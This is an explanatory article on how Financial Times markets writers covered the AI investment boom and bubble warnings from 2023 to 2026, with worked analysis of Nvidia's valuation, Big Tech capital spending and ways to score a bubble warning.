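# How the Financial Times's markets writers covered the AI investment boom and its bubble warnings, 2023–2026

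## Who writes about markets at the FT, and how to judge a bubble warning

The Financial Times (FT) is a London-based business newspaper read by people in finance around the world. Since 2023 its markets writers have covered the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) investment that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and the chips inside them. Investors have valued young AI companies in the billions, and the market value of Nvidia, the main designer of the chips, has risen from about $1tn in 2023 to more than $5tn. For most of that time, investors and journalists have argued about whether such prices make sense, and the FT has published both views.

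### Four strands of coverage

Most of what the paper publishes on the subject comes from four groups of writers, who do rather different jobs.

Lex, the oldest, is the FT's flagship daily opinion column. It first appeared in 1945, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Its writers pass short judgements on companies, such as whether a takeover price is too high or whether a spending plan can pay for itself. John Foley heads the column.

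Alphaville, the FT's finance blog, dates from 2006 and is free to read, and in November 2025 it added a weekly newsletter by Bryce Elder and the rest of the team, as InPublishing reported in *Financial Times launches free FT Alphaville newsletter on Substack*. Its writers like to take apart bank research and company accounts, often with jokes. Its editor, Robin Wigglesworth, told Sword in *FT Alphaville Editor on engagement, contrarianism and controversy in financial services* that it is not an opinion site, though its writers clearly have opinions. He worries about getting the mechanics of something wrong, but on whether a price will go up or down, he said, "I try never to say things like that anyway." Any assessment of Alphaville's record has to take that remark into account, because many of its sceptical posts don't forecast a price.

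Robert Armstrong, the FT's US financial commentator, writes the markets newsletter *Unhedged*, which is also a twice-weekly podcast. On the podcast, he usually talks with Katie Martin, an FT columnist. Episodes tend to end with the hosts going "long" or "short" something, market slang for betting on a rise or a fall. They have gone short cats, sharks and the luge, but also long ASML, a Dutch technology company, so listeners have to decide which bets to take seriously.

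The fourth group is the markets reporters, among them Ian Smith, the senior markets correspondent. They find out who is lending to whom, what fund managers are selling and which deals have stalled. When the FT reported in December 2025 that the investment firm Blue Owl had refused to fund a data centre, it made a claim that could be checked against documents or with the people involved. A Lex writer who calls a share too expensive is offering a judgement, which a reader can reject while accepting all the facts in the piece. Britain's Editors' Code (2026) leaves newspapers free to take sides but requires them to "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". The FT has largely adopted that code as its standard for complaints, according to Trans Media Watch's *Other codes*.

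The groups overlap. Jennifer Hughes was US markets editor before writing for Lex, according to Informa Connect's speaker profile. Foley joined Armstrong and Martin on the Financial Times' *Is Big Tech spending too much money?*, an Unhedged podcast episode about data centres. Toby Nangle, an Alphaville reporter who appears fairly often on the same podcast, used to manage investments professionally, according to the Financial Times' notes to *How to surf turbulent markets*.

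FT writers don't share a single view on whether there is a bubble, so a warning is usually better attributed to its writer than to the paper. Ruchir Sharma, an investor and regular FT contributor, declared that the US stock market was in a bubble. Martin and Armstrong then asked in the FT's *Are US stocks too expensive?* whether investors might simply be behaving rationally. Another FT columnist took the opposite view from Sharma on AI in a piece that the Irish Times printed as *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026).

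### What the argument is about

Much of the dispute depends on a few accounting terms. The forward price/earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the coming year. A share at $150 with expected profit of $5 trades on 30 times forward earnings. If analysts are too optimistic, the ratio understates how expensive the share is. A second measure, CAPE, avoids forecasts by dividing prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. However, it overstates how expensive a company is when its profits really have multiplied, because the average includes earlier years when profits were much lower.

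Capital spending, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders in the AI boom are the hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), which run very large cloud data centres. Under accounting rules, companies deduct this spending from profit gradually over the asset's expected life, and the yearly deduction is called depreciation. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $60bn on servers and spreads the cost evenly. If it expects the servers to last six years, depreciation reduces its profits by $10bn a year. If it expects three years, the reduction is $20bn a year. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer assumption makes its current profits larger and its shares look cheaper relative to them.

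A bubble means prices above any reasonable estimate of what the assets will earn. A boom is a surge of investment and rising prices, and it may end in heavy losses without being a bubble. The columnist in the Irish Times emphasized this distinction and described two costly mistakes that do not amount to a bubble. Investors may overrate a technology whose value nobody can yet know, or they may judge the technology correctly but back the wrong companies, as many did in the 1990s when they bought Yahoo, Lycos and AOL while Google was still in a garage. The columnist thought Meta's and Alphabet's valuations, at 25 to 30 times earnings, looked optimistic but not euphoric.

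Tim Harford, who also writes for the FT, gives two looser definitions in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025). He writes that a bubble exists when prices move away from fundamental values, or when people invest because they fear missing out or hope to sell to a greater fool. The second definition concerns motives, so buying could count as a mania even if the price were defensible.

Under the narrow definition, an honest overestimate does not count as a bubble, so a crash alone cannot show that the columnist was wrong, because the columnist explicitly said the boom might turn to bust. This position is coherent, but it can hardly be tested against share prices, and it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast that prices would hold.

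### Scoring a warning

FT pieces on AI make at least four kinds of claim, often in the same article, and each kind needs its own evidence. The claims are that a price is too high, that it will fall by some date or after some event, that the spending will not pay for itself, and that something has happened.

For a warning about price, the test compares the price on the day of publication with the lowest price since. In an invented example, columnist A warns about a share at $100, and it never trades lower. A year later it has reached $200, and columnist B issues much the same warning. The share climbs to $250, then falls 40 per cent to a low of $150.

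Both columnists expected a fall, and the price did fall. But A's call was premature, because the price rose after the warning and has not since fallen back to its level on that day. A reader who sold at $100 on A's advice could not have bought back for less, since the share still cost $150 at the bottom of the crash. B's warning passes because a reader who sold at $200 could later buy back at $150, a quarter less.

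The test has its own weaknesses. If the share had slipped to $97 in the week after A's warning and only then begun its climb, the lowest price since the warning would be $97, and anyone applying the test mechanically would credit A with foresight, although a 3 per cent fall is normal in a bad week. The depth and date of the low therefore matter too, and a shallow dip before a long rise does not make the warning right. A verdict of "premature" is never final, because the price can fall back to its level at the time of the warning years later. Prices also need adjusting for share splits, in which a company swaps each share for several cheaper ones.

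History suggests that it is reasonable to mark down even someone who foresaw a crash. The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 steep run-ups in the shares of whole industries since 1928, of which 21 ended in a crash, according to a summary of their paper by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor. Health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, which would have justified a bubble column by most standards, and then rose by more than 65 per cent a year on average for another three years. At that rate $100 becomes about $450, so a reader who ignored a warning in April 1978 could have sat through a later fall of three-quarters and still been ahead.

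Claims about timing are easier to check, when writers make them. "This will end when the next set of results disappoints" would be wrong if the results disappointed and the boom continued, but "This will end" can't be proved wrong because it has no date.

Claims about returns on spending take longest to judge, because a data centre has to earn its money over years and most of the centres in question are new. Share prices are a poor substitute, because a company's shares can rise while it wastes a fortune or fall while it invests well. It also matters whose returns a writer means. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the US kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, it could be good for the public and still be a terrible investment. Evidence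 that people find chatbots useful is therefore not enough to show whether Microsoft's shareholders will get their money back.

The accuracy of a factual report doesn't depend on what share prices do afterwards. If the FT reports that a lender has pulled out, and it has, the report is right even if the shares then rise.

### Can a column move a price?

It is hard to tell whether a bubble warning influenced investors, and knowing whether it was correct doesn't settle the question. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and the Financial Times devoted part of an Unhedged episode to the fallout, with the shares down more than a third from their October peak. Journalists and investors were both reacting to the resignation, and the journalists were also reacting to the investors, so gloomy FT coverage would have matched falling prices that month even if it had influenced no one.

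Two well-known studies of the Wall Street Journal tried to get round this problem. Neither looked at the FT.

Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, studied "Abreast of the Market", a daily column that recounts what shares did the day before. A computer program sorted the words of each column from 1984 to 1999 into 77 categories, and a statistical procedure reduced the categories to a single score that turned out to track pessimism. Tetlock then tested whether the score helped to predict the next day's change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, after allowing for recent returns, trading volume and volatility.

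When the column's pessimism rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), the Dow's return the next day was 8.1 basis points (0.081 per cent) lower, or about $8 on a $10,000 holding. The market recovered 6.8 of those basis points over the following four trading days. Real bad news about companies should have lowered prices permanently, so Tetlock attributed the pattern to a passing mood among investors. The column was also gloomier after the Dow fell. A trading rule based on the column's negative words would have earned 7.3 per cent a year before trading costs, but Tetlock doubted that any profit would remain after them.

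That still leaves open whether the column caused the mood or merely reflected it. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2012) addressed this by comparing journalists who took turns writing the same column, often on a fixed rota. In the second half of 1972, for instance, one writer had nearly all the Fridays and another most of the other days. A fixed rota doesn't depend on the day's news, so if the market tends to do better after one writer's columns than after another's, the difference is more likely to come from the writing.

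The researchers studied 9,552 articles and 25 regular columnists from 1970 to 2007. Their basic model, without the writers' names, explained 2.8 per cent of the daily variation in the Dow's returns. Adding the names raised that to 3.8 per cent, an improvement of about 35 per cent on a very small base. Letting each writer's effect vary with the market's latest moves raised it to 5 per cent, which suggests that some columnists amplified the prevailing mood while others damped it. Because an editor might have picked a particular writer after a bad day, Dougal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only past rotas to predict who would write. The estimates for individual writers became less certain, but the columnists as a group still helped explain returns.

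This is decent evidence that a market column can nudge prices. But the effect lasts only a day or two, and even the fullest model leaves about 95 per cent of the daily movement unexplained. It gives little reason to think that a Lex note in 2024 changed what investors would pay for Nvidia a year later.

Research that did use the FT is less conclusive about cause. *Quantifying the Relationship Between Financial News and the Stock Market* (2013) used six years of the FT's print edition. On days when the FT mentioned a company more often, its shares traded more heavily and their price moved more, but the number of mentions did not indicate whether the price would rise or fall. Casarin and Squazzoni (2013), in *Being on the Field When the Game Is Still Under Way*, compared front-page headlines in three financial newspapers during the crisis of 2008 and 2009. They concluded that the press and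 the markets had made each other more volatile, and that the FT was markedly pessimistic even when markets were calm. If the FT stayed that pessimistic after the crisis, an investor can learn rather little from one more gloomy FT headline about AI.

News reports may affect prices differently because they can give the market new information. The Wall Street Journal column mostly went over events that traders already knew about, but a reporter might reveal that a lender has pulled out of a data centre. If the shares drop within minutes of publication and stay down, the FT has plausibly moved the price by reporting a fact, which is different from persuading anyone that AI is a bubble.

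## Nvidia's share price, from $1tn to the 2026 sell-off

Nvidia first reached a market value of $1tn on 30 May 2023, when its shares touched $406.10 in early trading (about $41 after adjusting for the ten-for-one split of June 2024). The FT's news report, which the Irish Times printed as *Nvidia hits $1tn market cap as chipmaker rides AI wave* (2023), expressed little doubt about the price. Nvidia had just forecast quarterly sales of $11bn, more than 50 per cent above Wall Street's expectations, and analysts at Morgan Stanley could find "no historical precedent" for the size of the increase. The report mentioned that the shares had halved in 2022, but its only note of alarm concerned a statement by scientists about the risk of human extinction.

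The trading firm IG asked whether Nvidia was a "$1 trillion bubble of epic proportions", according to a later Irish Times article, *From $1tn to $5 tn in two years*. By March 2024 the company was worth more than $2tn, and the economist Torsten Slok was warning of an AI bubble bigger than the 1990s technology bubble.

### What FT writers said on the way up

The FT examined Nvidia's share price more closely in June 2024, when the company briefly became the world's most valuable at $3.3tn, or about $135 a share. Its feature, which the Irish Times printed as *Can Nvidia stay at the heart of the new AI economy?* (2024), opened with a London hospitality worker who had bought the shares on a friend's "hot tip" and struggled to remember the company's name.

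It then compared Nvidia with Cisco, a maker of networking equipment that overtook Microsoft in March 2000, at the top of the dotcom bubble. Cisco's shares had not regained their peak 24 years later. Both companies sold equipment to customers who were expanding faster than their revenues, and such a supplier can lose orders even if the technology succeeds. Large cloud companies accounted for almost half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and several were designing their own chips. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that week of a "speculative frenzy" and estimated that Big Tech would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in new revenue to recover its investment.

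Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, gave the FT two reasons to doubt the comparison with Cisco. Cisco's customers had built for demand they only hoped for, and some of their fibre was still unused. Nvidia's shares also traded on a much lower multiple of forecast profit than Cisco's had. The second reason depends on the forecasts, and analysts can be very wrong about a company whose sales have just risen 262 per cent in a year.

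In August 2024, the Financial Times' *Elliott says Nvidia is in a 'bubble' and AI is 'overhyped'* (2024) reported that the hedge fund Elliott had told its clients that Nvidia was in a bubble and that many supposed uses of AI were "never going to actually work". Nvidia's shares cost about $107 when the article appeared. They closed as low as about $94 in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs alarmed investors. The shares fell again after new limits on chip exports, which John Foley of Lex discussed on the Financial Times' Unhedged. Nvidia expected the limits to cost it $5.5bn.

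Within three months Nvidia was worth $4tn. Katie Martin and Aiden Reiter asked on Unhedged whether this reminded anyone of the dotcom bubble (*Is Nvidia really worth $4tn?*, 2025).

Lex made a fuller argument at the end of August 2025. The Week's *Nvidia* summarised it, and the economics blogger Jayakumar linked to an FT piece headlined "Nvidia's exuberant valuation is a tomorrow problem". The shares stood at 33 times forward earnings, but Lex wrote that Nvidia "looks positively cheap" on the PEG ratio, which divides that multiple by the expected growth rate of profits. For example, a share on 33 times earnings with profits growing at 50 per cent a year scores 0.66, while one on 20 times with 10 per cent growth scores 2, so a fast-growing company can look cheap despite a high multiple.

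But Lex thought most of the $4.4tn valuation rested on "punchy" assumptions about revenue after 2030, which a ratio based on next year's profit can't test. It also thought that Nvidia's gross margin of 72 per cent (the share of revenue left after direct production costs) was an "open invitation to competitors". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a compelling story about the future, Lex said, "but for now it really is just a story." Lex was warning about the price, but it gave no date and granted the opposing case a good deal of credit.

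In early October 2025, Foley and Robert Armstrong discussed the growing number of AI companies investing in one another in an Unhedged episode titled "AI peak is peak AI". The title reads like a call that the market had peaked, but Nvidia's market value passed $5tn three weeks later. On 20 November, "Nvidia's crazy day", strong results calmed investors in the morning but no longer did by the end of the session. Martin and Armstrong asked whether the numbers were soothing or scary, which was a fair question but not a forecast that can be checked.

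### Profit times multiple

The forward ratio is price divided by expected profit, so the price can rise only if expected profit, the ratio or both rise.

In February 2024, with Nvidia valued at around $2tn, its shares reached $818 (about $82 in today's shares), or about 31 times expected profit, according to the Bangkok Post (2024). That implies an expected profit of $2.64 for each of today's shares. When Nvidia's value reached $5tn in October 2025, the share price was $205.76, about 33 times expected profit, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Coming AI Bubble?*. Expected profit had therefore risen to about $6.24 a share.

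Nvidia's share price rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, while expected profit rose to almost 2.4 times. If the ratio of price to expected profit had stayed at 31, the share price would still have reached $193, so the higher ratio accounts for only about $12 of the $124 rise. The two sources may define the coming year a little differently, which could change the split somewhat, but expected profit would still account for most of the rise.

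Many of the early sceptics were caught out when Nvidia's shares rose even as their forward price-to-earnings ratio fell. The ratio was 49 in February 2023. It proved unsustainable and fell by more than a third in 12 months, but the share price rose because analysts raised their profit forecasts by more than enough to offset the decline.

Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio fell much further from early 2026. By late February it was below 22, compared with a five-year average of 37, and roughly level with that of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that the shares had just dropped 5.5 per cent in a day, after excellent results. A month later, war in the Middle East was pulling down markets worldwide, and BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia's PE sinks to seven-year low as war and AI angst weigh* (2026) put the shares nearly 20 per cent below their record.

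Nvidia's shares recovered over the summer. Quarterly revenue rose 106 per cent to $96.2bn and profit more than doubled to $59.7bn, according to Benzinga (2026). Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70 per cent for its next financial year, when analysts had expected 45 per cent, and its market value passed $5.4tn (The Brussels Times, *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value*, 2026). Yet by 8 November the ratio of its share price to expected earnings had fallen to 13, according to the title of Duprey's *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* (2026).

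| Date | Share price | Forward ratio | Implied expected profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $82 | 31 | $2.64 |
| October 2025 | $206 | 33 | $6.24 |
| Early November 2026 | about $174 | 13 | about $13.40 |

The last row is approximate because it combines a ratio and a price from a few days apart, but expected profit had more than doubled since October 2025 while the price had fallen 15 per cent. At the old ratio of 33, the share would have cost about $440. Investors either did not believe the analysts' forecasts or assumed that profits on this scale would not last.

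### The autumn 2026 fall

Nvidia's shares peaked in October 2026. On 20 November they closed 48 per cent below their record, according to Phillips (2026) in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*. They were trading at 15 times the previous four quarters' earnings, the lowest ratio since at least 2014. The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Coming Off Record Day, But What Comes Next?* (2026) gives the next session's price and percentage gain, which imply a close of about $125.50 on 20 November. The October record was therefore about $241 a share, a market value of $5.8tn.

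Huang reportedly resigned on 12 November after a scandal over his personal relationships, though this report has not confirmed either the resignation or the scandal. The losses that *Jensen Huang is Back* (Singh, 2026) calculates for existing shareholders imply that the shares had already fallen to about $174 by then. On that basis, about $67 of the fall came before the reported resignation and about $48 in the week or so afterwards. The scandal may also have caused some of the earlier loss, since an Unhedged episode about it came before the one on the resignation.

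Worries about the boom's circular financing predated both events. In September 2025 Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, one of its customers, so a slowdown in AI spending could reduce Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments at the same time. In August 2026 the journalist Howard French compared the financing forming around Nvidia to corporate Japan in the late 1980s. He was more worried about the company's ties to its customers than about its valuation.

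The midterm elections are a less convincing explanation. AI shares rose on the Wednesday after the vote and gave back the gains on Thursday. On the Financial Times's Unhedged, Martin and Armstrong considered whether investors were reassessing what a Democratic Congress would mean for AI or continuing an existing move away from the sector. The second seems more likely to me to explain most of the drop, because the shares had been falling since October and initially rose after the result.

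Interest rates affect valuations more mechanically, because investors discount future profits to account for the interest that money received today could earn in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $61 now, and at 6 per cent it is worth $56. The same change takes less than a dollar off $100 due next year. Higher rates therefore reduce a valuation most when it depends on the distant future, as Lex had said Nvidia's did. By early December investors widely expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates again the following week.

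The evidence on tariffs is thin. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) carried a tag for US tariffs on 25 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 4 per cent. The tag shows little more than that tariffs were in the news that day.

The market's reaction to Huang's return is the best measure of his importance to the share price. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31 per cent to $165.05, adding nearly $1tn to the company's value, while the Nasdaq 100 was up 6.8 per cent at noon, according to *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026). Most of the rise was therefore specific to Nvidia. The shares regained about four-fifths of what they had lost since his resignation, but none of their earlier losses.

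The recovery ended on 4 December, when the shares fell steeply after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and other AI shares also fell. Both reports contained new information for investors, and neither came from the FT.

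Nvidia confirmed the delay and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls. Its shares fell almost 8 per cent that day, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (梁, 2026). *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts* (Ivanov, 2026) reports a mid-afternoon price of $139.08, which valued the company at about $3.35tn. Investors had not given up on AI altogether, as Anthropic's newly listed shares rose more than 4 per cent to a record.

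### Which warnings look better now

The sell-off does not vindicate the warnings of 2023 and early 2024, which remain premature if brief dips soon after publication are left aside. At the low of 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares still cost three times what they had when the company was worth $1tn, and the company was worth one and a half times its March 2024 value. Elliott's warning does slightly better if judged purely as a trade, because a client who sold at $107 could have bought back about 12 per cent cheaper in April 2025. That chance was brief and did not return, even in the 2026 sell-off. The FT reported Elliott's opinion accurately, whether or not the opinion was right.

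The worries in the June 2024 feature have held up well, though it did not tell readers to sell. The following April, Nvidia's shares traded 30 per cent below that week's high. They later rose to more than three-quarters above that high, then lost the whole gain and a little more. By 4 December 2026 the company was worth about what it had been that week, although its quarterly revenue had nearly quadrupled.

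The share price later bore out every warning made when Nvidia was worth $4tn or more. The company was worth $4.4tn at the time of Lex's column, and its value had fallen by almost a third at the November low and by about a quarter on 4 December. But Lex deserves much less credit than those falls suggest, because most of the decline came after a scandal that had nothing to do with revenue in the 2030s. Just before Huang resigned, the shares were only about 3 per cent below their level at the time of the column, and the dip in March 2026 had also been modest.

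The fall fits Lex's reasoning better than Lex's timing. Expected profits for the next year held up while investors paid far less for each dollar of them, as they would if they had begun to doubt profits in later years. Whether those doubts are justified will depend on how long Nvidia's customers keep buying chips at this rate.

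## Big Tech's capital spending and the dispute over a bubble

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and the FT tracks their spending. They spent $245bn in 2024 and $410bn in 2025. In early February 2026 the FT reported that they planned to spend $660bn during the year, and by the end of April its total had risen to $725bn. The Irish Times printed the two reports as *Big Tech's 'breathtaking' $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* and *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech's AI spending plans rise to $725bn*.

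These totals appear to add up the top of each company's range, so they are closer to a maximum than a central forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the latest plans at between $720bn and $740bn. The four companies spent more than $210bn in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Larger totals usually include other companies. For example, the $828bn total in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes up to $88bn from SpaceX.

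Higher capital spending doesn't always buy more computing power. Microsoft said in April that more expensive memory chips and other components accounted for $25bn of its budget, and Meta also blamed component prices when it raised its spending plan by $10bn.

### How investors took the news

| Company | Plan in February | Shares after results | Plan in April | Shares after results | Plan in October |
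|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | down 11% | about $200bn | up 3% | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $185bn | down | $190bn | up 7% | $195bn–$205bn |
| Microsoft | about $140bn | down 18% | $190bn | flat | $170bn |
| Meta | $135bn | up 10%, then lost the gain | $145bn | down 6% | $135bn–$145bn |

The figures for the February and April plans are the tops of the ranges. Microsoft's February figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, and Amazon's April figure is the amount left after subtracting the other companies' figures from the FT's total. Most of the share moves came in after-hours trading, but Microsoft's February fall took about a week.

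Investors' reactions to higher spending depended partly on whether companies could show results. In February Meta said it would roughly double its spending, and its shares rose because it could show that AI was making its advertising more effective. Microsoft's shares fell furthest, after it reported cloud sales growth of 26 per cent, slightly less than expected, and disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of its $625bn of future cloud contracts. In April Alphabet raised its spending plan again, but its cloud revenue had jumped 63 per cent and investors were delighted. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the FT in February that "AI bubble fears are settling back in", but in April he told the paper that the bear thesis was "garbage".

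Investors grew nervous again in October. Meta's shares fell after its results, and an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called the fall an important signal. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon then published their results, and that each said it would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1tn of market value, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel contributed. Amazon had told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, but the headline of Nusca (2026), *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth*, suggests that this did not reassure them.

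By then the four companies also had much less free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after paying for capital spending. Fitzgerald calculated that their combined total over the previous 12 months was $62bn, down from $209bn a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter.

### What $725bn has to earn

A company that buys $100bn of equipment that lasts five years and is then worth nothing needs $20bn a year, after electricity, staff and other running costs, to get its money back. To earn a 10 per cent return as well, it needs about $26.4bn a year, because five yearly payments of that size, discounted at 10 per cent, are worth about $100bn today. If the equipment lasts six years, the required income falls to about $23bn a year.

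On that basis, the $725bn planned for 2026 would have to bring in about $191bn a year for five years, or $166bn a year for six. The $410bn spent in 2025 would have to bring in another $94bn to $108bn a year.

The calculation overstates the required income by treating all the spending as short-lived equipment. Alphabet says about 65 per cent of its recent technical investment went on servers and networking gear with six-year lives, and the rest on data centres that last from seven to 40 years. If all four companies had the same mix, and the buildings lasted 20 years, the requirement for 2026 would fall to about $138bn a year. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that every machine starts earning at once, although a data centre can take years to build. A year's delay raises the required income by a tenth. The calculation also ignores tax and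 assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first.

Companies can choose a longer life for their equipment in their accounts, but this doesn't make the chips earn money for longer. Bryce Elder of Alphaville discussed this in a column on "Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem", which DSHR's Blog's *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) quotes at length. The $680bn is Morgan Stanley's forecast of the depreciation that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could book over four years. The bank assumed that AI chips would last up to six years and buildings 15. Elder noted that most of the big cloud companies had been lengthening the assumed lives of their servers since 2020, and that one such change had allowed Alphabet to raise its 2023 earnings guidance by $3bn. Only Amazon had shortened them, in 2025.

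Companies start depreciating a data centre only when it opens, so most of the cost of current construction has not yet been deducted from their profits. Alphabet's yearly depreciation charge could quadruple by the end of 2028, based on Morgan Stanley's figures. Elder wrote that the companies' other costs would have to "collapse" for them to earn the profit margins that analysts expected. Meta, however, had just said that its total expenses might rise by 44 per cent.

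The obvious defence of a six-year life for chips is that customers are still renting ones from several years ago. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, replies that a chip can be fully booked and still barely profitable, much as airlines bring out old planes for Thanksgiving. His point is a good one, but it's hard to test while computing power is scarce and customers can't easily get newer chips.

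### Revenue needed and revenue so far

JPMorgan analysts expect $5tn of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and think the industry would need $650bn of annual revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain puts the requirement at $2tn. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University citing both estimates.

JPMorgan's lower estimate, $650bn of revenue a year, looks too lenient. That is 13 per cent of $5tn, and even with no running costs it would return 10 per cent only if the assets lasted about 15 years. If the assets matched Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings, the same return would require about $950bn a year after running costs. If they were all equipment that lasted six years, it would require about $1.15tn after those costs. Bain's estimate of $2tn leaves room for running costs. JPMorgan may have counted the assets or the return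 differently, but a threefold gap between two respectable estimates suggests that nobody should rely heavily on either.

Current AI revenue is well short of both, though it is growing fast. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold $92bn of services in the first quarter of 2026, about $24bn more than a year earlier. If all of that increase came from AI, it would amount to $96bn a year, roughly what the 2025 spending has to earn. But the companies would still have to pay their running costs out of that revenue. Adding OpenAI's sales to theirs would count some money twice, because OpenAI pays them much of its revenue for computing power.

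The cloud figures leave out the money companies make by using AI in existing products. Meta, which sells advertising, increased its revenue by about $14bn in the same quarter, partly because AI raised ad prices and kept users interested. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of that increase would have happened without AI, which is a large part of why the returns are hard to judge.

### "When's the crash?"

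In a column headed "This is nuts upon nuts. When's the crash?", Elder reported a comparison of US share valuations by Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, strategists at the stockbroker Panmure Liberum. DSHR's Blog quoted the column in July 2026. CAPE, which compares share prices with ten years of average profits, stood at 32.6 for the S&P 500 in 1929, 44.2 in 2000 and 41.0 at the time of the comparison. Profits were close to their long-term trend in 1929 and 2000 but were now far above it. Correcting for that raised the current CAPE to 67.6, the highest in US history by a wide margin. On a normal distribution, a reading that high would occur once in 43,432 years, although the strategists warned readers not to take this literally.

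The uncorrected figure of 41.0 is already worrying. The corrected figure of 67.6 depends on a big assumption, that about 39 per cent of the profits in the ratio are temporary. CAPE already averages ten years of profits so that a few good years don't make shares look cheap, and this adjustment corrects for much the same problem again. A second correction may still be justified if companies have been unusually profitable for most of a decade, but it assumes an answer to the question the two sides dispute, which is whether AI profits will last.

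Some recent profits look fragile. Alphabet's net income rose 81 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew 22 per cent. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together booked $69.2bn of non-operating gains that quarter, much of it from marking up investments, and these gains raised total S&P 500 profits by about 12 per cent, according to Baolian Wang, whom the blog also quotes. The blogger then raised the corrected CAPE by the same 12 per cent, to 75.7. That is a mistake, because one quarter is only a fortieth of the ten-year average of earnings, so the effect is well under 1 per cent.

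Valuations look much less stretched when measured against forward earnings. UBS's *Are equity valuations too high?* (2026) put the technology giants at about 30 times expected profits in January 2026, compared with more than 80 times for the market leaders of 1999. Both this measure and CAPE can be accurate, because CAPE uses an average of past profits, which lags when profits climb quickly. Capital Economics calculated that the rise in CAPE accounted for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2023, as reported in *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026), but part of that rise could reflect the same lag.

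The finance blog Coppola Comment had already used the phrase in Elder's headline, "This is nuts, when's the crash?", to name the middle stage of a bubble in a post on "Crypto-tulips" written after July 2017. It apparently borrowed the phrase from the FT. In that stage, everyone knows that prices are absurd, but people keep buying because they expect to sell before the crash, and prices spike. Used this way, the phrase is closer to a diagnosis or a running joke than to advice to sell immediately.

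Alphaville returned to the theme on 18 August 2026, in a column quoted in Tax Research UK's *This is nuts* (2026). It listed the closed Strait of Hormuz, a bond crisis in Japan, stressed private lenders and an American economy "propped up by an AI buzz". The quoted passage gives no date for a crash, and it was the blogger who wrote that the system "will break". Katie Martin had also warned in the FT in May, after the S&P 500 rose about 17 per cent in under seven weeks. The phrase "pre-crash mania", however, comes from Tax Research UK's *This could be as bad as 1929 and maybe very much worse* (2026), and it would be unfair to judge either FT writer by the blogger's wording.

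### The case that it's only a boom

The column in the Irish Times that called AI a boom rather than a bubble first appeared in the FT on 29 December 2025. It separated error from irrationality and gave a reason for the spending that doesn't depend on AI making much new money. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and AI could also disrupt social media, smartphones and online shopping. The companies that dominated those markets were worth trillions, so spending hundreds of billions to protect their businesses made sense as insurance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be unfortunate but that the risk on the other side was higher. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that Sundar Pichai of Alphabet had made the same argument in 2024.

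This is plausible for a single year. Alphabet was worth $3.8tn when the column appeared. If the $205bn it may spend in 2026 earned nothing directly, it would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing the whole company by a little over five percentage points. For Meta, then worth $1.7tn, the same calculation gives eight or nine points, which is expensive insurance for a company that sells advertisements. The spending also recurs every year. Meta spent about $70bn in 2025 and plans at least $135bn in 2026, so in two years it will have spent the couple of hundred billion dollars Zuckerberg mentioned, although some of that will surely earn a return.

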